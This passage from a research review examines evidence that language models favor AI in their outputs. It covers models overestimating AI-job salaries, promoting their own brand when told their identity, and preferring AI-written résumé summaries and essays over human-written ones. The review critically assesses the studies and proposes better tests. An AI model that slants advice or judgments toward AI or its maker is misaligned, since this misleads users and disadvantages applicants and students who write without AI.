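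## Advice that favors AI careers, products and automation

A chatbot may show pro-AI bias when someone asks it what to study or which software to buy. This bias is hard to establish because AI jobs may pay well, so a model that recommends them may be right. A preference for AI-written text doesn't affect this kind of advice, since the user gives the chatbot no text to judge.

### What models put at the top of a list

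Trabelsi and colleagues asked 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, the same 100 questions. Each answer was a ranked list of five recommendations. AI appeared in 75% of the 1,100 lists. When it appeared, its average position was 1.23, so it usually came first.

| Subject of the question | Lists that included AI | Average position of AI when included |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 41% | 1.3 |
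| Study | 99% | 1.1 |
| Careers | 61% | 1.7 |
| Startups | 99% | 1.0 |

These figures show how prominent AI is in the advice, which does not establish bias. The counting rule also makes some of them less surprising. Any item that mentioned AI counted, so an idea for "AI bookkeeping software" counted the same as a plan to build a language model. Ten of the 25 startup questions asked for software ideas, and a lot of new software uses AI somewhere.

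The wording of the questions matters too. Every question asked for the "top", "best", "leading", "strongest" or "most promising" options "right now", or in similar words, which encourages the model to name whatever is booming. *Where do LLMs learn to recommend AI?* (2026), an anonymous paper under review cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A model might mention machine learning much less to someone who asks which careers suit a patient person who likes working outdoors.

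### Salaries and degree programs

To test salary estimates, Trabelsi and colleagues used US government records of applications for H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. They matched 1,002 jobs with AI titles to 1,002 other jobs from the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models estimated each job's yearly salary from its title, occupation, location and industry.

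On average, the models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% and the others by 3.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. The difference was positive for all 11 models, ranging from 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Matched jobs can still differ, for instance in their city, so the researchers also ran a test that changed only the title. They took 495 pairs of one AI job and one other job, and showed the models each job's details under both titles. The AI title raised the estimate by 10.2% on average. In the records, the AI job's wage was only 2.7% higher than its partner's. Dividing one ratio by the other gives the excess:

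1.1017 / 1.0266 = 1.073, or about 7.3%.

If the models estimated a job's pay at $120,000 under its ordinary title, an AI title would raise the estimate to about $132,200. The difference in the records would justify an estimate of about $123,200.

The title swap is the strongest of these tests because it does not depend on how well the researchers matched the jobs. Both prompts give the same city, industry and occupation, so only the title can explain the change in the model's estimate. The questions also contain no phrase like "best right now" that could prompt a fashionable answer, so the test doesn't measure how often models recommend AI careers when people word their questions differently.

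It also doesn't show which part of the title matters. Replacing "data analyst" with "machine learning engineer" adds an AI term, but it also changes the occupation from analyst to engineer. Trabelsi and colleagues would have preferred to add or remove only the AI term, but the records had too few pairs of titles that differed only in that term.

A larger problem is that the researchers used the prevailing wage as their benchmark instead of the worker's actual pay. The prevailing wage is the going rate for an occupation and area, which the employer must at least match, and it usually depends on skill level too. Because the researchers matched jobs on occupation, state and wage level, the two jobs in a pair would have similar prevailing wages even if employers paid the AI specialist much more. The 2.7% may therefore understate the real premium, and some of the apparent overestimate could reflect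 accurate knowledge of what AI jobs pay. The same applications also list the wage the employer offered, so repeating the analysis with that figure would help.

The models also answered with only a number, and the researchers turned off or minimized their reasoning where possible. An assistant that works through the question or looks up salaries might do better.

The test on degree programs uses a different kind of record and a closer comparison. Models predicted how many degrees and other credentials a program had awarded in a given year, from facts such as the type of institution and the previous year's total. The researchers compared 304 yearly records of AI programs with 304 from neighboring fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. They measured the error in each prediction as

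error = ln((1 + predicted number) / (1 + actual number)).

Adding 1 keeps the formula defined for programs that awarded no degrees. By this measure, the models overestimated AI programs 28% more than the others. For example, if an AI program and a computing program each awarded 19 degrees, a model with this 28% gap that got the computing program right would predict about 25 for the AI program.

General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain this result, because the comparison programs were in computing too. But small programs affect the result a lot. About a third of the records had an actual count of zero, and predicting one degree instead of none doubles the ratio in the formula. Among programs with a record for the previous year, the excess fell to 15%. The models may have been especially optimistic about new AI programs, which often have no graduates yet.

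### A model's own brand

A model might also favor the company or product it is associated with. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) first gave models a list of good and bad words and had them write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. When used through their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote their own name after good words and the rival's name after bad words for 87% to 98% of the words.

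The preference vanished when Lehr and colleagues reached GPT-4o through the programming interface that software developers use. The website apparently gives the model hidden instructions saying that it is ChatGPT, and the interface does not. The preference came back when they added the line "You are ChatGPT". When they told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, it favored Gemini almost every time. It also favored Kingo, a model they had invented, when told that it was Kingo.

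They then tested whether this affects practical advice. In one case, the model rated a candidate for a marketing job who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. In the other two, it rated security software and a medical chatbot, each built on one of two rival models. The table shows how much higher, on a 7-point scale, GPT-4o rated each option when it was associated with GPT rather than Gemini.

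| What GPT-4o rated | GPT's lead when told "You are ChatGPT" | GPT's lead when told it was Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Job candidate | +0.18 | −0.07 |
| Security software | +0.12 | −0.28 |
| Medical chatbot | +0.15 | −0.55 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash was less consistent. Even when told its real name, it rated a medical chatbot built on Claude slightly above one built on Gemini. But across all 12 versions of the test, telling a model its real name shifted its ratings in favor of its own brand.

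The point differences are small, but the models' ratings vary so little that these differences could still change a ranking. Lehr and colleagues estimate that the option matching the model's assigned identity would score higher 65.6% of the time. When they repeated half of the tests and told the models to be neutral and unbiased, the figure was still 64.9%.

This result is closer to a label effect, with the label attached to the judge instead of the work. It is not self-preference as this report uses the term, because the models were not judging text they had written. The models favored one AI product over another, so the result does not show that a model would rate an AI product above a good one without AI.

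Newer models show a similar but narrower pattern. Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, asked 102 models to name and recommend brands in 42 categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude in 92% of their answers about AI assistants, compared with 15% for other companies' models. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and Chrome less often than other companies' models did. Models seem to favor their maker's assistant, but not everything their maker sells.

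### Investments

Investment advice provides weaker evidence of a pro-AI slant. In *Exposing Product Bias in LLM Investment Recommendation* (2025), one model, Qwen-Plus, put 31.57% of the money in Apple, and Apple and Microsoft were common choices across models. Both companies have ties to AI, but they are also among the largest and most famous in the world, and fame alone can sway a recommendation. Parikh cites a study of skincare products, Chu and Hou's *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), which found that well-known brands win when the specifications are identical.

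Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, compared sectors more directly. They gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and selling each of 427 large American stocks, and had each model decide ten times. The preference score for a stock was

score = |times bought − times sold| / 10.

Technology had the highest average score for only one of the six models, DeepSeek-V3, while energy came first for three. But the scores are absolute values, so a stock that a model sold ten times out of ten gets the same score as one it always bought. The scores measure how consistently a model bought or sold each stock, and cannot establish or rule out a slant toward technology. Technology is also a much broader category than AI.

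Researchers could adapt the title swap to company valuations. They could give a model two descriptions of the same company, with the same accounts, that differ only in whether its product uses AI, and compare the model's valuations.

### Human experts, algorithms and AI workers

Advice about automation may have the largest consequences for workers. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) compared models' stated trust in algorithms with their choices. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, such as piloting a plane or recommending music. All eight rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The models rated an "LLM agent" even lower than a plain algorithm.

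In a second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, together with the correct answers. In half of the trials, the expert had been right 90% of the time and the algorithm 50%, and in the other half these rates were reversed. The model then bet $100 on one of them. A model that always chose the better predictor would bet on the algorithm half the time. When the predictions were about student performance or repeat offending, the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time. They were also worse at identifying the better predictor when it was human.

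The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the models rated trust without any information about performance but placed bets using a track record, which a weak model may misread. In a control test with two algorithms, however, the models did no better with one name than the other, so general confusion doesn't explain why they leaned toward the algorithm.

The pattern changed when Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models from the GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5 families. These models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor, and the remaining bias toward algorithms was borderline. Their stated trust was now close to even on average, but it favored the algorithm more often than before. The stated trust is probably more relevant to a manager who asks a current model for its opinion without supplying performance data.

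In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to respond to the claim that AI-assisted hiring is better than human-only hiring at finding top candidates, and separately to the reverse claim, in 12 languages. They scored each answer from −2 to +2, with positive numbers favoring AI. All ten models had positive average scores, ranging from 0.29 to 1.04.

Most models rejected the claim for human-only hiring more firmly than they endorsed the claim for AI. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.00 on the first claim and 0.07 on the second, where positive scores favor AI. A model that considered the two methods equally good should disagree with both claims, scoring about +1 and −1, for an average of zero. Claude's average was 0.54, so it still leaned toward AI, but less than its score on the first claim alone suggests.

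These scores measure a shared opinion, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with. That opinion could be right, and "AI-assisted" hiring still includes people. Guey and colleagues still advise organizations not to rely on a model's own assessment when deciding whether to use AI in hiring. This seems sensible, since the model's advice could lead organizations to use more AI judges.

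The closest test of who should get the work is Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*. In it, 800 people and 21 models played a manager who assigns projects to a human or an AI worker. They knew how accurate each worker would be, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual task, on a scale from −100 to 100. The researchers fitted the choices with the equation

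log-odds of choosing the human = a + b × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + c × enjoyment.

The ratio b/c is the number of enjoyment points needed to make up for one point of accuracy. It was about 3.5 among the 200 people who were told nothing about the stakes. If the AI was 10 points more accurate than the human, people were less willing to assign the project to the human, and the human had to enjoy it about 35 points more than usual to offset this drop.

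The other 600 people saw projects with low, medium or high stakes. Their exchange rate was 3.0 at low stakes and 6.1 at high stakes. The models reacted much more strongly to the stakes than people did. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, but at high stakes, 19 gave it less. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, always chose the more accurate worker at high stakes when accuracy and enjoyment conflicted.

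This rule is not a pro-AI slant, because it also gives the work to the human whenever the human is more accurate. A slant would show up in the constant a, which describes the choice when the workers are equally accurate and the human has no preference. But as AI systems improve, a manager who follows such a model's advice on important projects would give more of them to AI, including projects people enjoy.

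None of these experiments tested whether models advise companies to replace employees with AI, so there is little evidence on that question. A direct test could give models two versions of a business case with the same costs, error rates and risks, one proposing to replace employees with an AI system and the other with an outside contractor. If models recommended the AI version more often, those figures could not explain the difference.

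### Where a pro-AI slant could come from

Trabelsi and colleagues suggest several possible causes of this bias. Training text often associates AI with growth and innovation. Models may also favor AI because developers present them to users as AI assistants, or because preference training rewards ambitious and agreeable answers. Another possibility is commercial interest, since most developers profit when people use more AI.

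If the slant toward AI comes from enthusiasm in the training text, base models should already show it before any post-training. Models trained only on text from before the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in 2022 should show less of it. Parikh's study of brands suggests that part of a model's preferences comes from pre-training. Given the sentence "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" to complete, a base model named Firefox in 13 of 20 attempts, although it named Chrome more often when prompted for a well-known browser.

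To test whether a model's identity as an AI assistant contributes to the bias, researchers could repeat the title swap with the same model, telling it that it is an AI assistant, that it is a human careers adviser, or nothing about its identity. In the existing salary test, the instructions called the model a "salary estimation assistant" and did not mention AI, yet the AI title still raised the estimates. The effect therefore doesn't seem to require an explicit reminder that the model is an AI, though the model may have learned that identity in training.

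Preference training can shift recommendations even when it includes hardly any examples on the subject. Parikh followed three open models through training and compared the brand that models usually name first with the one they usually recommend. During preference training, the share choosing the recommended brand rose by 11 to 24 points. Yet in the 260,000 pairs of answers used to train one model, the better answer named that brand only three times.

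Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the models that judge which training answers are better. GPT-4o rated the training answers for one of the three models, Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu's choices 8 points toward the brands that GPT-4o recommends. A bias toward AI careers might pass from the rating model to the trained model in the same way. Researchers could test this by running the title swap on these open models after each stage of training.

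Commercial interest is the hardest cause to establish. The identity experiments are evidence against a fixed bias toward the developer, because GPT-4o's preference reversed when it was told that it was Gemini. Google's models also did not favor Google's browser or search engine. But a developer could benefit from enthusiasm about AI in general even if its models don't favor its own products, and all 11 models in the salary test overestimated salaries for AI jobs more than for other jobs.

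A comparison with models from nonprofit developers might help, but only if those models had not learned from commercial ones. OLMo 3, for example, comes from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, but in half of its preference data, the preferred answers come from a model made by the company Alibaba. If OLMo 3 showed the same slant, it could have learned it from those answers.

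## Screening job applicants

The Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American professional body, has one of the more careful recent figures on AI in hiring. It surveyed more than 1,900 human-resources professionals and found that 27% of organizations used AI in recruiting (House, 2026, *The Real Impact of AI in HR*). Rework dates the survey to December 2025. SHRM lists screening and matching résumés among the most common uses, but also writing job postings and scheduling interviews, so at most 27% of organizations in the survey screened applicants with AI.

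Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports on a 2026 poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a company that sells résumé tools. In it, 79% said their company used AI somewhere in hiring, but only 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications. This poll and the previous survey are therefore closer on screening than their headlines suggest. Neither figure separates language models from older keyword-matching software. Large organizations adopt AI more often than small ones and receive more applications, so the share of applicants who face an AI screen is probably higher than the share of employers who use one.

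It is less clear how often a person checks the result. CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions* reports a poll in which 65% of hiring managers said AI automatically rejects applicants before human review. *Key findings*, from Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reports that employers use these tools early in the process, to score and rank CVs and written answers before anyone meets the candidate. Many employers told the ICO that the tools only supported human decisions, but the ICO suspects that some of the tools make the decisions. It saw the most tension between efficiency and human involvement when employers reject applicants.

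One company reportedly receives about 10,000 applications a year for 100 trainee jobs. At five minutes each, reading them all would take one person more than 800 hours. Recruiters who use a tool to avoid that work will mostly read the applications it ranks highly, so they may never see a good candidate it ranks near the bottom.

### How the résumé experiment worked

Newspapers have taken up the possibility that such tools favor applicants who write with AI. Clark (2026), in *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?*, calls it a new source of jeopardy in an already dismal hiring arms race. The main evidence is an experiment by Xu and colleagues. Their two-page version, published in October 2025, gave self-preference rates of 68% to 92%, while the longer revision gives 67% to 82% for the large models. The numbers below come from the revision.

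The researchers started with 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer, which job seekers in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools were common. They changed only the summary, the short paragraph at the top where applicants describe themselves. Each of nine models read the rest of the résumé and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model then saw its own summary and the human one, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

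The raw gap is the selection gap before adjusting for quality. Xu and colleagues also used two methods to estimate the gap at equal quality.

The first was a regression on measurable features of the text, such as its length, tone, grammar and how closely it matched the rest of the résumé. The regression also estimates a coefficient b for whether the judge wrote the summary. If two summaries have identical features, the odds that the judge picks its own are e^b to 1. For GPT-4o, b was 2.305, which gives odds of about 10 to 1 and the gap of 82 points.

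For the second, 18people recruited through the website Prolific chose the better summary without knowing who had written it. The gap is how often the judge picked its own summary when people preferred that one, minus how often it picked the human summary when people preferred the human one. If those rates were 99% and 5%, the gap would be 94 points. A judge that always agreed with people would have a gap of zero, however often they preferred its summaries.

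### Results against human summaries

The table gives the selection gaps in percentage points. For the last column, the researchers repeated the experiment with a different writing task, in which they told each model to polish the applicant's own summary without adding any skills, jobs or achievements.

| Judge | Raw gap | Gap at equal measured quality | Gap at equal measured quality, polishing only |
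|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The larger models almost never chose the human-written summary. The smallest model had no clear preference, but this may be due more to its limited ability than to fairness.

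The polishing test is more informative because the main experiment has a serious flaw. The model wrote its summary from the whole résumé, but the judge saw only the two summaries. In one example, the applicant's own summary, which contains a typing error, is a request for a customer-service job that would suit a friendly and outgoing person. GPT-4o's summary of the same résumé mentions a university degree, two languages, Microsoft Office and past work as a teacher, nursing aide, receptionist and cook. The judge was instructed to choose by relevance, skills and experience, and GPT-4o's summary plainly has more of these, so a recruiter who saw only the two summaries might well choose it too.

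The regression only partly corrects for this. It accounts for how similar the summary is to the rest of the résumé, but not for whether it mentions a degree. There are also few cases from which to estimate how GPT-4o's choice depends on quality, because a raw gap of 97.6 points means that it chose the human summary in only about 27 of the 2,245 pairs.

In the polishing test, where the two summaries should contain the same facts, GPT-4o's gap at equal measured quality fell from 82 points to 49, which is still odds of about three to one in favor of its own version. Before the adjustment for quality, the gap was 79 points, so GPT-4o chose its own version about 90% of the time. The last column is the better guide for a job seeker who asks a chatbot to tidy up a paragraph, but even there, some of the gap may reflect clearer writing that the regression did not capture.

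Xu and colleagues report that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even where human annotators preferred the human-written one. But this doesn't settle how much of the models' preference is bias. Each comparison had only three annotators, who judged 30 pairs each. Their task was also different, because they saw the full résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, whereas the models chose the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. Annotators could therefore prefer a vague but honest summary even if it made the candidate look weaker.

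### Little of the gap is self-preference

The comparisons between models suggest that an applicant would gain very little by finding out which model the employer uses.

In these tests, three of the models each chose between their own summaries and another model's. DeepSeek-V3 chose its own over GPT-4o's by a raw gap of 28 points, but GPT-4o also chose DeepSeek-V3's, by 39 points. Because GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries slightly more often than DeepSeek-V3 did, the 28-point gap is not evidence of self-preference.

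One way to remove the shared taste is to average the gaps that two models gave their own summaries when judging the same pair. If both like DeepSeek's text equally, one judge's positive gap cancels the other's negative gap. The table shows these averages for the gaps at equal measured quality.

| Models compared | First model's gap for its own text | Second model's gap for its own text | Average |
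|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | +12.0 | −17.9 | −3.0 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | +4.9 | −3.4 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | +15.5 | +1.9 | +8.7 |

The average is about 2 points overall and 4 points in the polishing test. Against human text, the same three models had gaps of 72 to 82 points. The raw average is larger, about 16 points, but still much smaller than the raw gaps of more than 95 points against human text.

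Most of what Xu and colleagues call self-preference seems to be a preference for AI text, mixed with real differences in content. This agrees with Żatuchin's finding for product descriptions. In the polishing test, Llama preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 33 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as substantial self-preference, but GPT-4o also preferred Llama's summaries, by 25 points. The annotators' judgments add little here because there were too few of them. For Llama against GPT-4o, the estimate based on those judgments was +13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to +47.

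So the bias mainly hurts applicants who write without a chatbot. Which chatbot the others used would matter much less, at least among these three.

### The simulated shortlist

Xu and colleagues also ran a simulation closer to real screening. For each of the 24 occupations, they drew five candidates at random and entered each one twice, once with the human summary and once with the judge's. The judge had to pick four of the ten entries for interview. They repeated this 30 times per occupation and averaged the results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B. A judge with no preference would pick two entries of each kind on average.

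The paper reports that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist. The differences were largest in sales and accounting and smallest in automotive work and agriculture. The confidence interval excluded zero for every occupation.

As with the 82% figure, the wording understates the result. The paper's chart plots the AI percentage minus the human percentage, so 23% and 60% are percentage-point differences. If the percentages are shares of the four places, AI summaries took about 2.5 places and human ones about 1.5 when the difference was 23 points, and 3.2 and 0.8 when it was 60.

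The advantage ratio r is the chance that an AI-assisted applicant passes a stage, divided by the chance that an equally qualified applicant who wrote without AI passes it. On this reading of the percentages, r ranges from 1.6 to 4 across occupations. If the percentages are instead the share of each group that made the shortlist, r ranges from 1.8 to 7. "60% more likely" would mean an r of 1.6, which is closer to the bottom of either range than to the top.

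### How much carries over to real screening

Real employers compare different people, and this alone should shrink the effect a great deal. Imagine a judge that scores applicants out of 100. Different people's scores have a standard deviation of 10, and an AI-written summary adds 2 points. If the judge compares two versions of one person's résumé, nothing else differs, so the AI version wins every time. If it compares two people picked at random, one of whom has an AI summary, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14. When the scores follow a normal curve, the chance that the AI-assisted applicant wins is

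Φ(2 / 14.1) = 0.56,

where Φ gives the area under the standard normal curve up to that point. The same 2-point bonus produces a choice share of 100% in one test and 56% in the other.

The simulation shows some of this shrinkage. The gap was 23 to 60 points in its pools of different people, compared with raw gaps of more than 95 points when the judge chose between two summaries of one person. The comparison is rough because the judge in the simulation was also picking from a list instead of a pair. The effect should shrink further in real pools, because the simulated judge read only summaries, while a full file also has a work history, qualifications and perhaps a portfolio. But applicants who use AI rarely use it only for the summary, and the bonus could grow if the model also rewrites the job descriptions and the cover letter.

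Neither test specified a job, and the simulation's prompt asked only for the best fit for "the role." A screener with a real job description could look for a particular license or five years of bookkeeping, which might make polish matter less. But it might also make polish matter more, because applicants can give the same description to a chatbot and get a résumé that echoes it.

The age of the models is another limit. None of the nine is newer than early 2025, and employers can now buy screening tools built on much better ones. Xu and colleagues rightly argue that models will keep writing and judging the same documents whatever their version, but we can't infer the size of today's gap from that. In their data, larger models had larger gaps. The gap for a given model also depends on how the model is used, since changing the prompt or using a panel of judges reduced it considerably.

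The evidence seems strong that models of that generation favor the AI-written summary when the applicant is the same, even when the AI only polished it. The size of the advantage in an actual hiring round is still unknown, so I would not apply the 82 points, or an r of 4, to a real employer.

### Better writing and human employers

Human employers reward better writing too, so part of a model's preference could be reasonable. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) tested how employers respond to better writing on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Between June 8 and July 14, 2021, 480,948 people signed up, and a random half got a writing tool while they filled in the profile that serves as their résumé. The tool underlined errors and suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and word choice. Unlike ChatGPT, it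 could not write text from a prompt.

People with the tool were 8% more likely to find work in their first month, and those hired earned 10% more per hour. They did not send more applications or ask for higher pay, and the marketplace's recommendation system ignored writing quality, so the difference came from how employers responded.

Wiles and colleagues asked whether the tool had misled employers. If good writing signals a careful worker, a tool that gives everyone good writing should lead to disappointing hires, but if it just makes a person's skills easier to see, employers should be as satisfied as before. Employers' private ratings did not fall, and they bought as many hours of work and rehired people as often. The researchers conclude that the tool helped employers understand what applicants could do.

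This is a reason not to treat all of a model's preference for polished text as bias. But the tool only fixed errors, and it helped weak writers most. A chatbot that rewrites a whole profile might hide differences that employers need to see. The experiment doesn't show whether this happens, or how many of the extra jobs came at the expense of other applicants.

### Interviews by AI

AI can also gather information about applicants and leave the judging to people. Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes an experiment by the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs. They randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters assessed each applicant's interview and standardized test and made every hiring decision.

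Applicants who spoke to the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to still be working there after 30 days. The last two figures imply that the extra recruits stayed about as long as the others, which is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that retention among those who started was 6% better. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI interviews to be worse.

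The AI seems to have drawn out clearer and more relevant answers. This shows that using AI in hiring need not make the decisions worse, and that its effect depends on which task it takes over. No model chose whom to hire, so the result isn't evidence about whether a model would favor AI-written answers.

### Tests of real screening software

There is little evidence on how commercial screening tools respond to whether a person or an AI wrote a CV. The closest is a small test described in *Humanless Resources?* by the campaign group Privacy International, which signed up as an employer for free trials of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in early 2026. Two staff members, one applying as a legal officer and the other as a technologist, each applied for ten identical listings, first with a CV they had written themselves and then with one written by ChatGPT.

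Both platforms scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the technologist's own, even though the ChatGPT CVs still had blanks to fill in, including a bracketed placeholder where the technologist's degree should have been. On Talenteria, the technologist's own CV scored between 1.9 and 3.3 out of 10, and the ChatGPT version between 4.4 and 4.57. On Manatal, the technologist's own CV mostly got a 28% match, while the ChatGPT version got 55% and 78%.

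The ChatGPT CVs may have scored higher because of keywords. According to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026), staff wrote bare-bones CVs but gave ChatGPT the entire job listing to work from. A person who tailored a CV to the listing might have scored just as well. The group could have separated the effect of keywords from a preference for AI writing by adding a human CV tailored to the listing and a ChatGPT CV written without it. The test covered only two applicants and two platforms, which is enough to raise concern but too few to measure bias.

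Scores for the same CV also varied, a problem that doesn't depend on who wrote it. The legal officer's own CV scored anywhere from 5.5 to 7.23 for the same job on Talenteria. In a later round, Privacy International set the platform to reject scores below 6. With that cutoff, chance could decide whether the same CV was rejected or went through to interview. The technologist would have failed with either CV. A preference for AI text changes the outcome only for applicants near the cutoff, where random variation can matter as much.

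Talenteria (2026) replied that AI scores can vary somewhat, as human reviewers' judgments do. The company has since switched to a newer model and now lets recruiters override the score, so the results may not apply to its current product.

Employers could produce better evidence themselves. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya is trialing an AI chat interview for graduate applicants. The Law Gazette reports that staff read the transcripts and make all the screening decisions. According to Legal Cheek, the trial will also compare the staff's scores with the AI's. If the firm knew which applicants had prepared their answers with AI, it could check whether the AI scored them higher, relative to the other applicants, than staff did. That would measure AI-text preference on real candidates, with experienced recruiters as the human baseline.

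## Grading student work and reviewing research

Researchers have studied automated essay scoring since the 1960s, and universities and exam boards have trained markers whose scores can serve as a human baseline. But most comparisons of machine and human scores cover only students' essays, so they don't show how a machine would score an essay by ChatGPT.

### How a model grades an essay

*Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues, 2026) tested model graders on essays from trial runs of Estonia's national exams. The official rubric has nine categories, such as argumentation, vocabulary and punctuation, each scored from 0 to 3, for a total out of 27. The researchers sent each essay to the model nine times, once per category. Each prompt contained the exam task, the essay, the criteria for that category and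 an instruction to explain the reasoning before giving a score. Grading 781 essays this way with GPT-4.1 cost about $20.

Human marks are an imperfect standard. In 2024, 8.5% of Estonia's final-year exam essays needed a third marker because the first two scores differed by more than 30%, and 60% of the 96 appeals led to a higher score.

Four of the five models gave most of the 9th-grade essays a total within the range of the human markers' scores, but the models' average scores differed widely. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 3.7 points below the human average of 16.1, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.7 points above it. On the 12th-grade essays, GPT-4.1's scores were 4.7 points too high, and still 4.3 points too high with a stricter prompt. A school that switched models could raise or lower a whole year group's marks even if the students' writing hadn't changed.

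An AI grader's marks can correlate closely with human marks and still be higher on average. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), Anthropic's coding agent graded handwritten university exams using detailed rubrics. Its totals had a correlation of 0.97 with the human totals but were 0.68 marks higher on average. That difference matters little to most students, but it can change the grade of someone just below a boundary.

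Model graders also give marks closer to the middle than human markers do. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. All three models gave the weakest work higher marks than the human markers had, and the strongest work lower marks. Averaging the three models' marks did not fix this, because all three models made the same error.

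The researchers tried 27 versions of the prompt on a fifth of the assignments. In the simplest, they told the model little more than that it was an experienced examiner at the university. In others, they added the rubric, the usual grade distribution, or an instruction to mark criterion by criterion. Claude and Gemini came closest to the human marks when the prompt included the grade distribution but no rubric, which suggests that a detailed rubric is not always the best way to control a model grader.

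According to the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays*, the models put 63% of Cambridge's essays in the same degree class as the human markers, compared with 53% at Nottingham and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan. The researchers suspect that agreement was highest at Cambridge because its grades had the narrowest range. That can't be the whole explanation, since Nottingham's marks had a smaller standard deviation than Cambridge's (6.8 points against 8.6). No one tested whether the type of assessment mattered. All the Cambridge essays came from invigilated exams, while all those from Manchester Metropolitan were coursework, for which students could have used AI.

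The models' marks depended more than the human markers' on stylistic features such as length, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans* (Mathew, Taher and colleagues, 2026) found that models graded longer essays with small errors more harshly than people did, and short or underdeveloped essays more generously. The generosity to short essays may be another case of models giving weak work marks closer to the middle of the scale. A chatbot can widen a student's vocabulary and remove small errors, so a student who used one would probably gain more from a model grader than from a teacher, though neither study tested this directly.

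### Scores for student and AI essays

To measure a grader's preference for AI essays, an experimenter needs four average scores: the machine's and people's scores for AI essays, and the machine's and people's scores for student essays. Then

excess = (machine − people, on AI essays) − (machine − people, on student essays).

Suppose a model scores AI essays 5 points higher than people do, and student essays 4 points higher. Four of the 5 points are general leniency, and only 1 is extra leniency toward AI text. Separating the two requires model and human scores for both kinds of essay, and each essay study below lacks at least one of these four scores.

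Bevilacqua, Oketch and colleagues (2023), in *When Automated Assessment Meets Automated Content Generation*, compared more than 15,000 human essays with about 3,000 by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They trained seven scoring programs on human essays that already had marks, then had the programs score the GPT essays too. After adjustment for length, the two programs that are small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, scored the GPT-3.5 essays higher than the human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, BERT's average was 0.78 for the GPT-3.5 essays and 0.68 for the human ones. Simpler programs scored the human essays higher. One that relied mainly on word lists and sentence length gave the human essays 0.72 and the GPT-3.5 essays 0.65.

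*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that graders based on language models favor GPT text. That is true of BERT and RoBERTa, but no one gives these models a rubric and a prompt, so the result may not apply to a teacher who pastes essays into a chatbot. The larger problem is that no person scored the GPT essays. The human essays came from American pupils in grades 7 to 10 and from people learning English, and GPT-3.5 may well have written better than most of them. BERT's 10-point gap could therefore be too large, about right or too small.

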